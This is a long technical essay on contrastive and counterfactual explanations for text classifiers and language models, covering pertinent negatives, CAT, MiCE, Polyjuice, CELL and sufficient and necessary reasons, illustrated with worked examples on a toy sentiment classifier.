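"Dull cast, slow plot" scores −3.0. "A film about two brothers" scores −0.5 because none of its words has a weight. Both have empty pertinent positives, so someone who saw only the pertinent positives could not tell the damning review from the neutral description.

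Only absent words can explain these two results. "A film about two brothers" is negative because it lacks "great" and "wonderful", either of which would flip it. "Dull cast, slow plot" needs both words to flip, since its score is −1.0 with "great", −1.7 with "wonderful", and 0.3 with both. The pertinent negatives therefore distinguish the texts, but only indirectly, because the explanation leaves out "dull" and "slow", the words that make one word of praise insufficient.

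An empty pertinent positive correctly describes a classifier that needs no evidence for one of its classes, as a spam filter may need none to let a message through. Even so, Artelt and Hammer consider it uninformative and suggest giving only the pertinent negative in such cases. They left inputs with empty pertinent positives out of their experiments on the four tables. When they applied the method without a term for realism to small images of digits, few pixels or none were often enough to keep the class.

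They also suggest forcing the program to keep some features. For text, requiring at least one word achieves little, because "cast" alone scores −0.5 and is as valid an answer as "dull". It works better to require a margin, such as a score of −1 or lower for the kept words. Then "dull" (−2.0) and "slow" (−1.5) qualify, but "cast" does not. "A film about two brothers" has no pertinent positive, because the full sentence scores only −0.5. The margin separates the two texts, but someone has to choose it, and the empty text qualifies again if the margin is 0.5 or less.

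The median base values from the 2019 paper do not help much either. Dhurandhar and colleagues note there that the median of a sparse feature is zero, so zero is the base value for any word that appears in fewer than half of the training texts. A text with the median count of every word would contain "the", "a" and a few other common words, and the example classifier would put it in the same class as an empty text.

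### What the software needs from its user

To apply the method to word counts with Alibi, Seldon's implementation, the user would supply the classifier and the range of values each feature may take, then run the two searches separately. According to the source code, the program stops with an error if the "no information" value is missing.

For word counts, the user should set the uninformative value to zero by hand. If the program takes medians from the training texts instead, it can treat deletions of common words as additions. For example, if the median review contains "the" eight times and the review in question contains it five times, deleting one "the" counts as an addition because it moves the count farther from eight. In the pertinent-positive search, the program gives the classifier only the amount by which each feature has moved, so the classifier receives zero for an untouched feature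 even if the user declared some other value to be uninformative.

If the classifier is a black box, the program has to estimate slopes. It raises and lowers each feature by 0.001 by default and compares the classifier's outputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, one estimate takes 20,000 queries. The program makes two estimates per iteration and by default runs ten rounds of 1,000 iterations, so explaining one review could take up to about 400 million queries. The actual number would be lower because the program skips the estimate whenever the class condition already holds.

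The estimate can also fail completely, for example with a decision tree that checks only whether "awful" occurs in the text. Adding 0.001 of "awful" does not change the tree's prediction, so the estimated slope is zero and the search never leaves its starting point. Changing the count by whole words would work in this case.

The 2019 method estimates slopes by changing all features at once in random directions, which takes fewer queries but adds noise. The error bound that Dhurandhar and colleagues cite contains the factor (q + d)/q, where d is the number of features and q the number of directions. With 10,000 words and 100 directions, the factor is 101, so the bound allows an expected squared error of roughly a hundred times the squared length of the true slope. The bound also applies only to smooth classifiers, which excludes decision trees. Seldon describes its implementation as most suitable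 for images and for tables without categorical features.

### A close parallel in chemistry

Chemists have used the method on data that closely resembles a bag-of-words. In *Accurate Clinical Toxicity Prediction using Multi-task Deep Neural Nets* (2022), Sharma, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues, including two of the 2018 authors, predicted whether molecules are toxic. One of their two representations was a list of 4,096 entries recording which small chemical fragments a molecule contains. Like a bag-of-words, it doesn't record how the parts fit together. The other representation was an embedding that a neural network learned from more than 100 million molecules.

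The embedding gave the best predictions of whether a drug would fail clinical trials because of toxicity. But the team ran the explanation method only on networks that used the fragment list, because people can read fragments. The explanations therefore don't describe the network with the best clinical results. Anyone who wants readable pertinent negatives for text faces the same choice between word counts and embeddings.

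The program collected ten pertinent positives and ten pertinent negatives for each of 9,424 correctly classified molecules. Simple carbon fragments often appeared in both lists, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to how common these fragments are. A word such as "the" could end up in both lists for the same reason. The researchers also point out that a pertinent negative identifies the missing fragment but not where it belongs on the molecule. For text, this would be like learning that "not" is missing without learning which word it should precede.

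As a check, they compared the fragments with published lists of fragments known to cause toxicity. If the method works, the known fragments should appear more often among the reasons for calling a molecule toxic than among the reasons for calling it harmless. This was true for the laboratory tests on cells and for the clinical data, but not for the tests on mice, which supplied 7,602 of the 9,424 molecules. That failure may only mean that the published lists are a poor guide to toxicity in live animals.

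### Word vectors have no zero

Each number in a bag-of-words vector corresponds to a word, but an embedding spreads a word across all its numbers, and no single number has a particular meaning. Raising or lowering the fortieth number in a word's vector, for example, does not add anything to the text or remove anything from it, so the rule that separates the two searches cannot be applied.

The coordinates of word vectors are arbitrary. Suppose that "great" has the embedding (1, 0) and a linear classifier has the weights (2, 0), so the word scores 2. Rotating every embedding and the weights by 45 degrees turns "great" into (0.71, 0.71) and the weights into (1.41, 1.41). Every word keeps its score, so "great" still scores 2. But both coordinates of "great" are now nonzero, and its L1 norm has risen from 1 to 1.41. Two classifiers that agree on every possible text can therefore get different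 explanations, because the L1 penalty and the direction rule depend on the choice of axes.

Setting a word's whole vector to zero is not a reliable way to remove the word. The zero vector is generally not the embedding of any word, so the classifier receives an input unlike anything it saw in training. Another option is the 2019 rule for categorical features, which treats the most common value as the uninformative one. In English text, the most common word at each position would usually be "the", so removing "great" from the review would give "The cast, wonderful score, slow plot".

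The 2018 method cannot add a word to the input of many embedding classifiers. These classifiers receive a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each word, and the method adds numbers to an input of fixed size. It can change the six vectors of a six-word review but cannot insert a seventh. Changing a vector amounts to replacing a word rather than adding or removing one.

The shifted vector will also almost always fall between real words, so the program has to map it to a nearby one, which can undo the change of class. For example, a classifier might use a single number as each word's embedding and add these numbers to the bias. "Great" is 2.0, "decent" is 0.3 and "large" is 0. The rest of the review, including the bias, scores −0.2. The smallest shift that brings the total to the boundary moves "great" from 2.0 to 0.2. The nearest word is "decent", but "Decent cast, wonderful score, slow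 plot" scores 0.1, which is still positive. The class changes only when the program tries the next nearest word, "large". With hundreds of numbers per word, the nearest word can also differ in ways unrelated to sentiment.

"Smallest" also has a different meaning for word vectors. "Great" and "awful" occur in many of the same sentences, so their embeddings may be close despite their opposite meanings, and swapping one for the other could count as a small change. El Zini and Awad argue that the size of a contrastive explanation is better measured by the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, and that embedding distance is better suited to checking that the edited text keeps its content. An autoencoder could keep the search close to real text, but *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by some of the researchers behind the original method,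 uses language models and fluency constraints instead.

### Averaging makes neutral words matter

A simple way to represent a whole text as one vector is to average its words' embeddings. A linear classifier then scores the text as the average of its words' individual scores, plus the bias. Suppose the review's six words have the same weights as before, which add up to 2.3, and the bias is −0.3. The words average 0.383, so the review scores 0.083, which is positive.

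Adding two words with zero weight, such as "overall" and "today", leaves the sum at 2.3 but raises the word count to eight. The score becomes 2.3/8 − 0.3 = −0.0125, so the review is classified as negative. Adding only one of them gives a score of about 0.029, which is still positive. Both words are needed to change the class, so the pair is a pertinent negative.

The slightly longer review "Great cast, wonderful score, slow plot overall" has seven words and scores 0.029. Adding a neutral word lowers the score to −0.0125, which flips the class. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words and only "great" and "wonderful" have positive weights, each of the 9,993 words missing from the review is a complete pertinent negative. "Awful" and "today" are equally good answers if size means the number of words. Even a mildly positive word with a weight of 0.05 would flip the class, lowering the score to about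 −0.006, because its weight is below the average of the words already in the review.

The explanations are accurate, because adding "today" does change this classifier's prediction, but they don't mean that "today" expresses a complaint. Neutral words push the average towards zero, where the bias determines the class, so adding enough of them moves any text to the default class.

### Comparing two classes inside the network

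Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, work with the hidden vector instead of searching among embeddings. This vector is the last list of numbers a neural network computes for a text before the class scores. Each class has its own list of weights, and its score is the sum of the hidden numbers, each multiplied by its weight. To compare two classes, the method subtracts one list of weights from the other to get a direction, u. The gap between the two scores changes only when the hidden vector moves along u.

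For example, let the weights be (2, 1) for "attorney" and (0, 1) for "paralegal", and let a biography have the hidden vector h = (0.5, 3). The scores are 4 and 3. The second number adds 3 to both, so it cannot explain why the network prefers one to the other. Here u is (2, 0). The method projects the hidden vector onto that direction using the formula

C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u

which gives (0.5, 0). The scores are now 1 and 0. The gap is still 1, and everything that supported both classes equally is gone.

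To measure how much a word matters, the program masks it, recomputes the hidden vector, and compares the "attorney" share of the two classes' combined probability before and after. If masking a word changes h to (0.1, 3.5), the gap between the two classes' scores shrinks from 1 to 0.2 and the share falls from 0.73 to 0.55, so the word gets a value of 0.18. The projection preserves the gap exactly, and the gap determines the share, so a program could get the same value from the two original scores without projecting. The result is therefore contrastive because of the choice of a specific rival class, not because of the projection.

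Here the person asking chooses the contrast class, whereas the 2018 method leaves that choice to the program. Jacovi and colleagues tested this approach on a classifier that assigns short biographies to 27 professions. Masking names and pronouns in biographies classified as "paralegal" lowered that class's share against "attorney" by an average of 10.5 percentage points. The average drop was 1.2 points against "accountant" and 0.02 against "composer". About 9% of the paralegals in the data are men, compared with 62% of the attorneys. The classifier was using signs of gender mainly to separate two similar jobs, which a single importance score for each word would not have shown.

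A similar pattern appears in a task where a network classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When all the content words of the second sentence also appear in the first, the network tends to predict "follows". Removing the information about this overlap from the hidden vector reduced the network's preference for "follows" over "neither" by 0.433, but reduced its preference for "follows" over "contradicts" by only 0.006. The technique removes only information that a linear classifier could detect, so a small effect does not prove that the network did not use the overlap in its earlier layers.

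The method does not provide pertinent negatives, because a program can mask only words that are present. El Zini and Awad group it with pertinent positives, which it resembles only loosely. Masking one word and keeping the rest tests whether that word is necessary, whereas a pertinent positive must preserve the predicted class when everything else is removed.

The hidden vector does have a shortest route to the other class, which in the example runs along u from (0.5, 3) to (0, 3), where the two scores are equal. But there may be no text whose hidden vector is (0, 3), so finding words that produce the change is as hard as before. Masking requires another run of the network for each word or phrase. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) says that such methods may become intractable for long inputs with many possible contrast classes, so it adds methods based on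 slopes.

Specifying the contrast class may also matter less on average than the paralegal example suggests. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive and ordinary attributions for three families of language model on four text-classification data sets, including the biographies. The two kinds of attribution largely agreed, and they matched equally well with the words people marked as reasons. They could still differ greatly for particular classes, and the effect of names and pronouns was concentrated in a few pairs of professions.

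## The view that only fluent rewritings count as contrasts

A search over word counts can show that "Great cast, wonderful score, slow plot" is positive partly because "awful" is missing, but it does not produce a review that contains "awful". Many researchers who work on text consider such an explanation unfinished. Chemmengath and colleagues observe that people overlook small unrealistic patches in a generated picture but notice any oddity in a sentence. On this view, a list of words to add explains nothing unless adding them yields a text that someone could have written.

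The explanation is therefore a counterfactual text, an edited version of the original that the classifier puts in another class. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word. The size of the change is the word-level Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines the task in much the same way, as modifying a text minimally so that its class changes.

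One argument for fluency concerns readers. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) draw on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that when people imagine how things might have gone differently, they prefer alternatives that are close to what happened and don't require a strange coincidence. Wu and colleagues treat fluency in a text as the counterpart of likelihood in an event.

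Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, want edits that read naturally so that the predicted class does not change merely because the input is unlike the classifier's training data. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an unnatural edit, in which an adversarial program turned "I am very disappointed with the service" into "I am very witty with the service". No customer would write the second sentence, though such edits may change the classifier's prediction.

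A fluent rewriting also specifies where the new word goes. The word-count classifier gives the review plus "awful" a score of −1.7 wherever the word appears. But a neural network that processes words in order may treat "awful slow plot" and "awful wonderful score" quite differently, and the answer "awful" alone doesn't indicate which placement is meant.

### How CAT edits a headline

CAT (Contrastive Attributed explanations for Text), a method by Chemmengath and colleagues, adds topics to the edit. Small additional classifiers score a text for 42 attributes, such as politics, medicine, hockey and cryptography. Twenty-two attributes each have their own classifier, trained on HuffPost headlines, and a single classifier trained on posts to internet discussion groups covers the other twenty. These attribute classifiers need not share any training data with the classifier under study.

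Let x be the original text and x′ an edited one. As before, s is the classifier's score for the original class and r its highest score for any other class. The score for attribute i is ζᵢ (zeta). The program looks for the x′ that maximises

maxᵢ |ζᵢ(x′) − ζᵢ(x)| − β · N(x′) + λ · (r(x′) − s(x)) + η · p(x′) − ν · d(x′, x)

The first term is the largest change in any attribute, which rewards edits that clearly shift the topic. N(x′) is the number of attributes whose score changes by more than a threshold τ (tau), and subtracting it keeps the list of topics short. The third term rewards a high score for a rival class. The fourth, p(x′), is the probability a language model assigns to the text, and d(x′, x) is the Levenshtein distance.

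Chemmengath and colleagues inspected explanations of 50 training examples and chose the weights λ = 5, β = 3, ν = 2 and η = 1, leaving the first term unweighted. If the classifier's scores are probabilities, a second edit incurs a penalty of 2, so it is worth making only if it raises the rival class's probability by at least 0.4, other things being equal. If attribute scores also run from 0 to 1, the first term can add at most 1, while the other attribute term subtracts 3 for each attribute that crosses the threshold. Without the other terms, these two favour edits that leave every attribute just below the threshold, which is the opposite of the first term's purpose.

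The search works in rounds:

1. An attribution method, Integrated Gradients, ranks the words of the text by their influence on the classifier.
2. The program hides an influential word behind a mask. For an insertion, it puts a mask to the left or right of the word instead.
3. BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words from the words on both sides, fills the mask. This step is infilling, and the program keeps BERT's likeliest suggestions.
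4. The program scores every candidate with the objective and carries the best few into the next round, where each receives one more edit.

Keeping several candidates makes this a form of beam search. The search can recover from a first edit that looked good but did not lead to a solution. Chemmengath and colleagues acknowledge that it can still miss a smaller edit that would have worked.

Chemmengath and colleagues give the example of the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders", which a classifier labelled as science and technology. CAT changed one of the eight words, replacing "file" with "tax", and the label became business. CAT's output listed entertainment and politics as added topics and cryptography as a removed one. They connect "tax" with the two added topics and "file" with cryptography, since people often encrypt computer files.

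The new headline is grammatical, but a journalist probably wouldn't write about "illegal film tax traders". CAT's edits to encyclopedia entries tend to read better. For example, CAT changes "Dinik is a village in Croatia" to "Dinik is a lake in Croatia", and the class changes from village to natural place.

Topics help choose among edits that all change the predicted class. A headline about technologies being a waste of time and money moves from science to business if "jobs" replaces "technologies", but also if "investment" replaces "time". Chemmengath and colleagues find the first edit more informative because the second leaves the headline's subject unchanged. Participants in their user studies also rated explanations with topics more highly than those without.

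But a topic label describes the output of the attribute classifiers, and the classifier under study may never have used that topic. In one example, replacing "chrome" with "rust" in the description of a sink changed the verdict from "follows" to "contradicts". CAT's output listed space as an added topic, and Chemmengath and colleagues suggest that this is because rust matters in space exploration. A simpler explanation for the changed verdict is that a sink cannot be both chrome and rust-coloured. Chemmengath and colleagues concede that topics drawn from news are often little help with restaurant reviews, where a negation alone can change the prediction.

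### Automatic results

Chemmengath and colleagues compared CAT with two earlier methods, GYC (from *Generate Your Counterfactuals*) and MiCE (from Ross and colleagues). They used 500 texts from each of four collections: AgNews headlines, DBpedia encyclopedia entries, Yelp reviews, and sentence pairs from a natural language inference (NLI) data set. GYC and MiCE suit different kinds of classifier, so CAT ran on both. In each cell of the table, CAT's figure comes first.

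| Data | Compared with | Flip rate | Edit distance | Content kept | Fluency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgNews | GYC | 1.00 / 0.42 | 0.22 / 0.40 | 0.87 / 0.77 | 1.01 / 1.13 |
| Yelp | GYC | 1.00 / 0.70 | 0.23 / 0.49 | 0.88 / 0.61 | 1.09 / 1.32 |
| DBpedia | GYC | 1.00 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.52 | 0.89 / 0.55 | 1.05 / 1.33 |
| AgNews | MiCE | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.19 / 0.42 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 1.01 |
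| Yelp | MiCE | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.11 / 0.35 | 0.96 / 0.86 | 1.04 / 1.09 |
| DBpedia | MiCE | 1.00 / 0.81 | 0.09 / 0.28 | 0.96 / 0.90 | 1.06 / 1.23 |
| NLI | MiCE | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 0.25 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 1.03 / 1.14 |

The flip rate is the share of texts for which the method found an edit that changed the class. Edit distance is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the original, and "content kept" is the similarity between the embeddings of the original and edited texts. The fluency ratio is a language model's average error on the edited text divided by its error on the original, so 1 is ideal. On the NLI pairs, GYC produced no valid contrasts, while CAT flipped every pair, with an edit distance of 0.08.

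CAT's clearest advantage is the size of its edits, which are between about a third and just over half as large as those of its rivals. Its advantage in fluency is harder to interpret because the fluency ratio favours small edits. Suppose a language model has an average error of 3 per word on a 20-word review, and an edit replaces one word with a jarring one that has an error of 8. The average rises only to 3.25 and the ratio to 1.08, even though any reader would notice the word. A method that changes one word in ten can therefore score close to 1 with edits that fail the standard Chemmengath and colleagues set for text. The measure of how much content is kept also favours small edits, since changing one word changes a text's embedding only slightly.

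### Three other ways to write the contrast

MiCE first trains a language model, T5, to associate words with classes, then uses it to edit the text. For training, it masks the words that most influence the classifier, puts the text's label in front, and trains T5 to restore the missing words. For editing, it puts the contrast class in front instead, so that T5 fills the gaps with words suited to that class. It uses binary search to vary the share of the text it masks, up to 55%, and stops at the first round of edits that yields the contrast class.

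Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews, discussion-group posts and multiple-choice reading questions. It changed the class of every film review, with an average edit distance of 0.17. Without the training stage, it still flipped 99.5% of the reviews, but the distance more than doubled to 0.36. Training therefore mostly makes the edits smaller. Keeping the edits small also requires the labels in both stages, since using them in only one left the distance at 0.33 or more.

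For 76 of the reviews, people had also written edits that reversed the meaning and happened to flip the classifier's prediction. These edits were similar in size to MiCE's, with an average edit distance of 0.15 against 0.18, but MiCE edited only about 30% of the words that people changed. Evidently, several quite different small edits can flip the prediction for the same text, so finding one gives no reason to think its words are the only ones that matter.

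MiCE also does not guarantee that every part of its edit is needed. Ross and colleagues would like edits where no smaller part would be enough to reach the contrast class, but searching for them takes too much computation, as a single round can already involve 180 candidate texts. According to *CREST* (2023), optimising directly for closeness, as MiCE does, can make the texts less fluent and less likely to belong to the intended class.

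GYC rewrites the whole sentence instead of filling gaps. It uses GPT-2, a language model that produces text one word at a time from a set of internal numbers. GYC first adjusts those numbers until GPT-2 reproduces the original text, then adjusts them further to raise the score of a class the user has chosen. It also rewards variety, so that it doesn't just return the original. For example, one of its rewrites of "I am very disappointed with the service" is "I am very pleased to get a good service".

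With this freedom, GYC turned the headline about film studios into "Movie Studios to sue juveniles psychiatrically", which is neither close to the original nor sensible. Madaan and colleagues found the opposite problem with CheckList, a tool that substitutes words using templates and word lists and ignores the class. It preserved the content of Yelp reviews better than GYC (0.85 against 0.61) but changed the class of only 4% of them, against 70% for GYC. They measured these changes with a separate classifier trained for the purpose. That is a reasonable test of whether a text's meaning has changed, but a rewriting offered as an explanation has to flip the classifier it is meant to explain.

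Polyjuice is less tied to any particular classifier. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, each marked with one of eight codes for the kind of change, such as "negation", "insert" or "delete". The user supplies a sentence and can also specify a code and the places to change. From "It is great for kids", the program can write "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". The user runs the classifier only after these versions are written, then chooses the ones of interest.

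This may not count as explaining a classifier, because the classifier has no influence on the writing. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, describes the classifier as merely a filter on the results. One advantage of the separation is that Polyjuice also produces changes that ought to change a classifier's prediction and don't. If a classifier still labels "It is great for no one" as positive, it has probably misinterpreted the sentence. But Polyjuice has to be trained on paired sentences, and *TIGTEC* (2023) objects that these do not exist for every classification task. Its sentences are also not always fluent. Crowd workers judged that 76% to 86% of them, depending on the data set, were probably written by a native speaker.

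### What a replacement conceals

Replacing "great" with "awful" in the example review gives "Awful cast, wonderful score, slow plot". The result is readable and differs from the original by one word, and the word-count classifier scores it −3.7. But the edit both removes "great" and adds "awful", and either change alone is enough to make the score negative.

Other replacements that look just the same work for different reasons.

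| Replacement | Removal alone | Addition alone | Both | What flips the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great → awful | −0.2, negative | −1.7, negative | −3.7, negative | either half |
| great → dull | −0.2, negative | 0.3, positive | −1.7, negative | the removal |
| wonderful → boring | 0.5, positive | −0.7, negative | −2.0, negative | the addition |
| wonderful → dull | 0.5, positive | 0.3, positive | −1.0, negative | only the two together |

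In the second row, "great" is a necessary word and the addition of "dull" is irrelevant. In the third, "boring" is a pertinent negative and the loss of "wonderful" is irrelevant. Someone who sees only the edited reviews cannot tell these cases apart, and may well wrongly conclude from the third that the review needed "wonderful" to be positive.

If a replacement counted as a deletion plus an insertion, the first three rows would fail the strict standard that Ross and colleagues would like to meet, because part of each edit is already enough to change the classification. Levenshtein distance counts a replacement as a single edit, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

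CAT's objective even favours the ambiguous edit. Deleting "great" and replacing it with "awful" both have a distance of 1, but the objective rewards a higher score for the rival class without limit. The replacement, at −3.7, is therefore preferred to the deletion, at −0.2, unless the fluency or attribute terms outweigh the difference. The 2018 objective stops rewarding a change once the rival class is ahead by the chosen margin. Most of the examples that Chemmengath and colleagues print are replacements.

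Their plus and minus signs do not recover the distinction. For the headline about film studios, the program reports the topics gained and lost over the whole edit. It does not test whether removing "file" alone would have been enough, although the result, "Movie Studios to sue illegal film traders", is a fluent headline and testing it would take only one more run of the classifier.

Ross and colleagues came closer by collecting removals and insertions separately. They took 902 reviews whose predicted class MiCE had flipped with very small edits, and looked for words that it removed or inserted more often than their frequency would suggest. For edits toward the negative class, the most over-represented removals included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10", and the insertions included "awful", "disappointed" and "4". This showed that the classifier relied too heavily on numerical ratings. In one case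 MiCE changed "7/10" to "4/10", and the classifier labelled the review negative although it was still full of praise. But that single edit adds an entry to both lists, and the lists do not show whether the classifier was reacting to the missing 7 or to the new 4.

Pertinent positives have no place in this scheme. A counterfactual text always changes the class, so it cannot show which small set of words would have been enough to keep the class the same.

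### Allowing only insertions or only deletions

The natural reply is to forbid replacements. A program that can only insert words finds words whose absence matters, and one that can only delete them finds necessary words. Polyjuice already has separate codes for inserting and deleting short phrases, and CAT can add a mask next to a word instead of masking the word itself.

A fluent rewriting then has to change more words. Inserting "awful" alone into the review gives something like "Great awful cast". A more natural version, "Great cast, wonderful score, slow plot, awful ending", scores −1.7, but it adds two words, and "ending" is there only to give "awful" something to describe. Likewise, deleting "great" leaves "Cast, wonderful score, slow plot", which is awkward. Deleting "great cast" leaves "Wonderful score, slow plot", which reads well and scores −0.2, but "cast" had no effect on the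 class. Like the extra pixels that the autoencoder added to the digits, these extra words make the explanation look better but are not part of the reason. With a classifier that averages word embeddings, they could even change the class by themselves.

Some contrasts cannot be made naturally by inserting a word. In "Dinik is a village in Croatia", "village" and "lake" would fill the same place, so an author who uses one leaves out the other. A defender of fluent edits can fairly say that in such a sentence the presence of "village" and the absence of "lake" are a single fact about what the author wrote. This also fits Lipton's account of contrast, in which an explanation compares what happened with the corresponding part of the alternative.

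The effects of "village" and "lake" are still separate facts about the classifier, which can respond to one word and ignore the other. Checking this takes two extra runs, one on "Dinik is a in Croatia" and one on "Dinik is a village lake in Croatia". Nobody would write either sentence, so a strict believer in fluency would distrust both results because the classifier may be reacting to the broken grammar. That worry is reasonable for a neural network but groundless for a bag-of-words model, which doesn't represent grammar. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far to trust a given classifier's behaviour on odd sentences, which can be investigated for each classifier and need not be settled by a rule about what counts as an explanation.

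Requiring fluency also limits which absences a program can discover, because a language model supplies the words to try. Polyjuice discards a rewriting if GPT-2 assigns it a much lower probability than the original, and Wu and colleagues warn that stricter filtering may also remove surprising changes that are fluent. If a classifier had learned to react to an improbable word, CAT would find that word only if BERT suggested it. MiCE is more likely to find such a word because its editor is trained on the same texts as the classifier. When Ross and colleagues planted a stock phrase in a classifier's training data as a false clue, 17.2% of MiCE's edits inserted it. An attribution limited to the words present could not have identified the missing phrase.

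### From classifiers to language models

The same methods now serve to explain systems that write text. A large language model returns a response and not a class, so there is nothing to flip in the usual sense. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, replace the class with any score that means something to the user. The program looks for the smallest change to a prompt that makes the new response differ from the original response by at least a set amount on that score. In symbols, it minimises f(x₀, x) subject to

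g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

where x₀ is the original prompt, x the edited one, LLM(x) the model's response to x, f the number of masked and refilled pieces, and g the score.

One choice of g is how strongly the new response contradicts the old one, as judged by a separate model, and another is how much less helpful the new response is. In one example, a model answered a question about right-wing conservatism by saying that political trends are complex. When the prompt asked about conservatism without "right-wing", the model gave the opposite answer. This edit is close to a deletion, and the changed answer shows that "right-wing" is a necessary part of the prompt.

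The simpler of the two search procedures, m-CELL, extends CAT's approach. It splits the prompt into pieces, masks and refills each in turn, keeps the best result, and repeats with the remaining pieces. For n pieces it needs up to n(n + 1)/2 responses from the model, which is 210 for a 20-word prompt split into single words but 80,200 for a 400-word document. The main procedure, CELL, is limited to a fixed number of responses, which it divides between new edits of the original prompt and further changes to promising edits.

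On 500 prompts about moral questions, CELL found a less preferred response in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on the model and the size of the pieces, and a contradictory one in 58% to 79%. Luss and colleagues also asked a language model to edit the prompt so that the response would contradict the original. This worked in 12% to 15% of cases, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL.

The gap shows how much a method gains by running the system it is explaining. It does not show that language models are bad at writing contrasts, because the model that wrote the edits was small, with 8 billion parameters, and had one attempt per prompt, while CELL could try many edits and see the result of each. CELL's rate may also be somewhat too high. A model that samples its words at random can contradict itself when it answers the same prompt twice, and the contradiction score does not control for this. CELL's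 rate was 75% at the least random setting and 84% at the most random one.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) accept that a rewriting may not flip the outcome, and they make use of the ones that don't. Their paper, *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, was presented in April 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. A reward model scores responses to a prompt, and developers use it to train language models to give responses that people prefer. When the model scores two responses, the one with the higher score counts as preferred, so there are two possible outcomes, as in sentiment analysis.

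For each of 15 qualities, including helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity, the language model GPT-4o picks out the words in a response that bear on that quality. It then rewrites the response around those words, making the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. A rewriting that reverses the preference is a counterfactual, and one that does not is a semifactual, which supports an "even if" explanation. In one example, a student asks for advice about a school exam. Making the preferred answer vague lowers its score, but it still beats the other answer, while making it encourage cheating reverses the preference.

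Unlike CAT and MiCE, the semifactual identifies a change that leaves the decision the same. It is also clear again whether something was added or removed, though for whole ideas instead of words. Encouragement to cheat was absent from the preferred answer, and adding it reversed the preference, so it acts as a pertinent negative. But GPT-4o may change many words to make an answer less helpful, and the method does not establish which of them the reward model responded to.

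## The view that necessity and sufficiency must hold across many texts

A counterfactual text shows how a classifier treats one alternative to the original. Replacing "great" with "awful" makes the example review negative, but replacing it with "wonderful" leaves it positive, with a score of 1.1. Some researchers therefore hold that a single altered text proves little about a word. On their view, a word is sufficient if the class stays the same however the rest of the text is filled in, and necessary if the class changes no matter what replaces the word.

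Pertinent positives fall short of this standard because the method tests them with only one set of values for the remaining features. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three tests of whether a set of features is sufficient. A baseline sufficient reason preserves the class when each remaining feature takes one fixed value. A robust sufficient reason preserves it for every value the remaining features can take within some range. A probabilistic sufficient reason preserves it with high probability when the remaining values are drawn at random.

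A pertinent positive found without an autoencoder is a baseline sufficient reason, meaning that it is enough to produce the prediction when every other feature is set to zero. "Great" is sufficient in this sense, but it is not a robust sufficient reason because other words, such as "awful", can outweigh it.

### Sufficient and necessary reasons

The strictest version of this view comes from logic. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the class whatever values the other features take. Other researchers call this a sufficient reason. A contrastive explanation, or necessary reason, is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to produce a different class. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would be enough.

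In *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, Ji and Darwiche (2023) illustrate sufficient and necessary reasons with Susan, a patient whom a classifier judges susceptible to a disease. Susan is over 55 and overweight, and has blood type A. Her age and blood type together are a sufficient reason, because the verdict would be the same at any weight. Her age alone is a necessary reason, because a younger Susan would get the opposite verdict. Her weight and blood type together are the only other necessary reason, because changing both can reverse the verdict but changing only one cannot.

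For the film review, let the features be the seven words that carry weight, each either present once or absent. Six minimal sets of changes make the review negative.

| Change to the review | New score |
|---|---|
| remove "great" | −0.2 |
| add "boring" | −0.7 |
| add "awful" | −1.7 |
| remove "wonderful" and add "not" | −0.7 |
| remove "wonderful" and add "dull" | −1.0 |
| add "not" and "dull" | −0.9 |

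By this definition of "minimal", the pair "not" and "dull" counts.

Every sufficient reason for the positive class must include the presence of "great" and the absence of "boring" and "awful". It must also include two of these three facts: "wonderful" is present, "not" is absent, and "dull" is absent. There are therefore three sufficient reasons, each with five parts. One of them fixes every word except "slow" and "dull". Even in the worst case, where both appear, the score is 0.3.

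This answer is more complete than "great" because it includes both the words that must be present and those that must be absent, and nothing written in the remaining two places can overturn it. But the example has only seven weighted words. With a vocabulary of 10,000, every sufficient reason would have to include the absence of every word with a weight of −1.8 or lower.

### How each kind of reason determines the other

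The three sufficient reasons follow mechanically from the table. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave it with no member in common with at least one of those sets. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the necessary reasons, and vice versa. They derive this from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theorem about diagnosing faulty systems.

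A sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every necessary reason. If it shared none with some necessary reason, making all the changes in that necessary reason would flip the class while leaving the supposedly sufficient reason untouched, so it would not be sufficient. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every necessary reason is sufficient, because the features outside it never contain a complete necessary reason, and so no change to them can flip the class.

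In Susan's case, the necessary reasons are age alone, and weight and blood type together. Any hitting set must contain age and either weight or blood type, so age and weight together form a second sufficient reason.

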